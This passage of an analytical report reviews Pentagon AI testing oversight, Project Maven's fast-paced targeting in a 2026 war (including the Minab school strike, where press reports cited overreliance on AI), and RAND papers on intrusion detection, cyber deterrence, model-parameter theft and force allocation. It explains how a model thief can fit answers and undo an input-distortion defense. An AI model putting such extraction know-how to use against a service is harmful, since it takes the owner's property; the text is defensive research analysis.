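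GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff had taken on more programs than they could handle, including some in fields they did not know. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some left the list because they had finished testing or the DoD had cancelled them. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) added two details that matter for AI: the office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast track to the field.

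GAO identified a greater risk of undetected faults but no case in which one had reached the troops, and it did not examine AI systems separately. According to the lawmakers' letter, the DoD had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026, which will make it harder for outsiders to follow what happens next.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 takes a similar approach. It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, and lists testing and certification among the areas where the department should remove obstacles. RAND also wanted the DoD to adopt AI faster, but with more investment in testing.

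### Project Maven

Project Maven is the hardest case for the 2019 report's account. It began as a program to help analysts search drone video, and Tarraf and colleagues classed it as mission-support AI. Drones collected the video in a war zone, but it was processed in the United States. Analysts could check what the software flagged and discard the mistakes.

By 2026 the military was using Maven much closer to combat. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven system helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the war that began on 28 February. That averages at least one target every 86 seconds. Many teams would have worked in parallel, and planners may have prepared some targets in advance, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Still, at that pace it is unclear how closely people could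 check the software's output.

Maven's growth fits the team's forecast for mission-support AI. But its use in choosing targets has the fast tempo and grave consequences of operational AI, which the team had expected to take more than ten years. One system does not refute the forecasts, because they were about use throughout the DoD and allowed for exceptions. Maven does show that a system can move from one class to another as commanders find new uses for it, and that a test for the old use may not cover the new one.

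One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web (June 2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision.

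None of these accounts shows that poor testing caused the deaths. If the intelligence was out of date, a program that had passed every test could still have relayed the wrong target, and a hurried officer could have approved it. Testing could reveal that kind of failure only if it covered the data, the software and the people together, at the speed of a real campaign.

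## What do Grana's models say about cyberattacks and stolen AI models?

RAND's team found AI hard to test partly because an enemy can try to fool it. Grana's own papers model such opponents mathematically: an intruder hiding in ordinary network traffic, an attacker deciding whether a threat is real, and a customer who wants to copy the AI model behind a service.

### Finding an intruder inside a network

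Many security systems monitor the edge of a network or look for known signs of an attack. Intruders get past both, often with a phishing email, which half of recipients may open even after training. The first computer they reach rarely holds what they want, so they move from machine to machine collecting passwords. In *A Likelihood Ratio Detector for Identifying Within-Perimeter Computer Network Attacks* (2016), Grana, Wolpert and colleagues built a detector that looks for this movement, because it creates extra network traffic whatever tools the intruder uses.

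The usual alternative is an anomaly detector, which measures only how improbable the traffic would be on a normal day. Suppose one computer normally sends another an average of ten messages in ten minutes, and an intruder on the first computer would raise the average to 15. If messages arrive at random, as the model assumes, the chance of seeing exactly five messages on a normal day is 3.8%, and the chance of exactly 15 is 3.5%. A simple anomaly detector would therefore treat five messages as about as suspicious as 15.

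The likelihood ratio separates them. For this one connection it is

P(traffic | intruder) / P(traffic | no intruder) = e^(−5) × 1.5^n

where n is the number of messages. Fifteen messages give a ratio of about 3, which points to an intruder, and five give about 0.05, which points strongly the other way.

In a whole network, nobody knows when each computer was compromised. The model assumes that a compromised computer sends its normal messages plus a few malicious ones, and that each malicious message compromises the computer that receives it. To calculate how probable the traffic is under an attack, the detector has to add up the probabilities for every order in which the computers could have been compromised and every possible set of times. If an intruder starts on one computer and can reach ten others in any order, there are 9,864,101 possible sequences, including those that stop partway,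 and the times in each sequence vary continuously.

The researchers therefore used random sampling. Their program starts a simulated attack at the first computer and repeatedly draws a random time and target for the next malicious message until the observation period ends. It then calculates how probable the real traffic would be if the attack had happened that way. Averaging these probabilities over many simulated attacks approximates the full sum.

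Each experiment used 400 simulated periods of activity, half of them with an attacker. A slow attacker sent malicious messages at 3% of the normal rate over 1,500 units of time, and a hasty one sent them at 50% of the normal rate over ten units. The team reported that the likelihood ratio detector never did worse than the anomaly detector at any false-alarm rate. It was clearly better in 20 of 22 comparisons at false-alarm rates below 5%.

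Some of this success was guaranteed, because if the models of normal and malicious traffic are both right, no other test can catch more attacks at the same rate of false alarms (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). The experiments in which the researchers gave the detector a wrong model of the attacker are more informative. Random errors in the assumed message rates, with a standard deviation of up to 30%, made little difference. The detector also kept its advantage when its model had the attacker heading straight for the target but the attacker explored side branches. When the model included every route and the attacker took only one, the detector's advantage at low false-alarm rates was modest.

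For a more realistic test, Grana and colleagues used nine months of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering 11,362 users and 22,284 computers. The full network was too large for the calculation, so they extracted two small, busy parts, each from one hour of data. They kept the real layouts and average message rates but simulated the messages and the attacks. The malicious traffic ran at 10% of the normal rate for 60 minutes.

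The likelihood ratio detector did better than the anomaly detector from all five starting points in both networks. But both detectors did worse than on the invented networks, because the attacker could often reach only a few machines (three of 21 in one case). In some runs, the anomaly detector did no better than guessing and the likelihood ratio detector did only slightly better.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated traffic followed the statistical rule built into the detector, while real traffic rises and falls through the working day. The researchers also gave the detector the identity of the computer that any attacker would compromise first. They noted that an anomaly detector can avoid mistaking lulls for attacks by looking only for increases, but they did not compare their method with such a detector. A 5% false-alarm rate is also still high in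 practice, because hourly checks would produce more than one false alarm a day for each small group of computers.

### Deterring attackers with claims they cannot check

False alarms matter even more to a government that plans to retaliate. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, a 2019 RAND working paper by Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, studies this problem, and a journal published a version in 2022. Classic deterrence theory assumes that the defender can show its weapons and knows whom to strike back at. But cyber weapons often depend on flaws that the target does not know about, so showing the weapon lets the target fix the flaw. The defender also cannot reliably tell who attacked it.

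Their game has an attacker and a defender. The defender is either strong or weak at retaliating, which is set at random and known only to the defender. The defender announces "strong" or "weak". The announcement can be false, and making it has no direct effect on the defender's payoff. The attacker then decides whether to attack. An alarm may sound, more often if there was an attack, and the defender decides whether to retaliate.

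In the paper's first example, 40% of defenders are strong. The alarm sounds in 80% of attacks, but also in 45% of cases when nobody has attacked. The payoffs are:

| | Defender retaliates | Defender does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacker −3, defender −0.1 (strong); attacker −2, defender −0.35 (weak) | Attacker 1, defender −1 |
| No attack | Attacker −2.6, defender −0.8 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

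Retaliating after a real attack helps the defender, perhaps by stopping an attack in progress, but never fully makes up for the loss. Retaliating by mistake hurts both sides.

Complete deterrence is impossible in this game. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would know that every alarm was false and would never retaliate, so attacking would be safe. Complete honesty is also impossible, because if the attacker believed every announcement, either the strong or the weak defender would gain by lying.

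The model does have a partly honest equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Strong defenders always announce "strong", and weak ones do so 44% of the time. The weak ones have no reason to change because they do equally well with either announcement.

In this equilibrium the attacker attacks 87% of the time after hearing "strong" and only 41% after hearing "weak", so the announcement does not work by frightening the attacker. A defender who has announced "strong" retaliates whether or not the alarm sounds, so the attacker can't avoid retaliation by holding back. A defender who has admitted weakness retaliates only after an alarm, and then 81% of the time. Attacking this defender raises the risk of retaliation from 37% to 65%, which gives the attacker a reason to hold back.

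Overall, the attacker attacks 71.5% of the time. In another equilibrium, where the attacker ignores the announcement, the figure is 77.2%. The defender's average payoff is −0.322 with signalling and −0.375 without. (The paper prints −0.298 and −0.36, which do not follow from its own parameters, but signalling comes out ahead either way.)

The second example uses different numbers and produces what Welburn and colleagues call "anti-deterrence". Signalling raises the chance of an attack from 26% to 73%, but the defender's average payoff improves slightly, from −0.260 to −0.249. One reason they give is that the defender makes fewer mistaken retaliations, though in this example mistakes stay at about 11% of all games and fall only as a share of retaliations, from 60% to 14%. The other reason is that the extra attacks come mostly when the defender is strong and gains most from retaliating. Strong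 defenders' gains outweigh weak defenders' losses.

Both results depend on which equilibrium is used for comparison, and the paper does not settle how players would reach one. Whenever the partly honest equilibrium exists, so does one in which the attacker ignores the announcement and always attacks, and the defender always retaliates. The defender's average payoff is then −0.25 in the first example and −0.24 in the second, better in both cases than with signalling.

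In these examples, a correct retaliation recovers between 65% and 90% of the damage, and the game ends before the attacker can respond. Being attacked more often would look much worse if retaliation recovered less or started a longer fight, so it would be rash to take this result as advice to welcome attacks.

### Hiding a model's parameters from its users

In the model-theft paper, the defender creates the uncertainty. For example, a service might predict a number from a single input x with the formula α + βx. A thief can send many inputs, fit a line to the answers and find the slope β. Adding random noise to the answers doesn't stop this, because noise that averages zero cancels out over enough queries.

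Grana proposed changing the input before the model sees it:

altered input = (1 + γ)x + γλε

Here ε is random noise with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, γ sets the size of the distortion, and λ sets how much of it is random. Because the distortion grows with x, it does not average out. The estimated slope approaches β(1 + γ) instead of β as the thief sends more queries.

The cost is that honest customers get less accurate answers. If the inputs average zero, the mean squared difference between the altered and unaltered answers is

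(βγ)² × (Var(x) + λ²)

where Var(x) is the variance of the inputs. With β = 2, γ = 0.25, λ = 1 and Var(x) = 1, the thief's estimate tends to 2.5 and the squared error is 0.5. Setting λ to zero would halve that error, but the service would then give the same answer every time and be easier to copy.

A thief who knows λ can undo the protection. The scatter of the answers around the fitted line has a standard deviation of βγλ, so dividing it by λ gives the error in the slope:

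β = estimated slope − (residual standard deviation / λ)

In the example this is 2.5 − 0.5/1 = 2, the true value. Proposition 3, the paper's formal statement of the result, omits the division by λ, although equation 10 in the proof includes it. The omission makes no difference when λ is 1. If λ were 2, the scatter would be 1, and the thief would calculate 1.5 using the proposition as printed and the correct value, 2, using equation 10.

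The service therefore has to keep λ secret. Grana expected a defender facing a clever thief to vary both γ and λ at random, but the paper does not model that contest. It relies on deterrence. A thief who knows that the estimates could be badly wrong may decide that stealing them is not worth the effort.

The loss of accuracy can be much smaller in logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower will default. It calculates a score in the same way as before, then converts the score to a probability with an S-shaped curve. With β = 2 and γ = 0.25 again, α = 0 and no random noise, the distortion raises the score for an input of 3 from 6 to 7.5, but the probability barely changes, from 99.75% to 99.94%. For an input of 0.5, the score rises only from 1 to 1.25, and the probability rises from 73% to 78%. The largest distortions occur where the curve is nearly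 flat, so they do little harm to the predictions, but a thief who converts the probabilities back to scores still gets the wrong slope.

Grana simulated 100,000 inputs and found that the error in the probabilities was negligible. Those inputs were widely spread, so most fell on the flat parts of the curve. A service whose customers mostly ask about borderline cases would lose more accuracy.

A defender can also exploit inputs that tend to move together. Suppose two inputs each have a slope of 2 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and there is no random noise. Exaggerating both slopes by 25% gives a squared error of 0.9. Exaggerating one and shrinking the other by 25% cuts it to 0.1, because the two errors largely cancel. The thief's estimates, 2.5 and 1.5, are still each off by 0.5.

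Researchers who tested the defence in 2025 found it ineffective. Grana's 2020 paper contains a partial answer to this criticism. He designed the method to protect a model's parameters and said it did not directly address a thief who trains a separate neural network to imitate the model's answers. But even a thief who wants the parameters to build a rival service may lose little accuracy. In the first example, the thief's copy has the wrong slope, 2.5, but its squared error against the true model is 0.25, half that of the answers honest customers receive, because fitting a line removes the random noise.

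A survey from 2025 describes the method as altering only suspicious queries. The paper's formula alters every query, so honest customers share the cost.

In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI firms of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation copies a model's behaviour without recovering its parameters, so Grana's method doesn't protect against it.

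### Splitting up military forces

Grana also used game theory to study how finely an army should divide its forces. DARPA was developing "Mosaic warfare", which *Distributed Kill Chains*, by O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, describes as assembling a force from many individual platforms, like tiles in a mosaic. In 2019, DARPA asked RAND to examine the idea. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) uses a classic game in which two commanders spread their forces over several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. An army that moves only in blocks of three leaves openings, because an opponent with single units can send four to beat a block and one to take an undefended field. The researchers found that the advantage of smaller units shrinks as the forces grow. If units fail at random, a finely divided force can tolerate more failures,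 but only when the total force is small. When units have different capabilities and the battlefields respond differently to them, the advantage of splitting lasts at any size. The same three researchers also report this result in a journal article, *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2021). They recommended further studies with real targets, mixed forces and weapons that run out.
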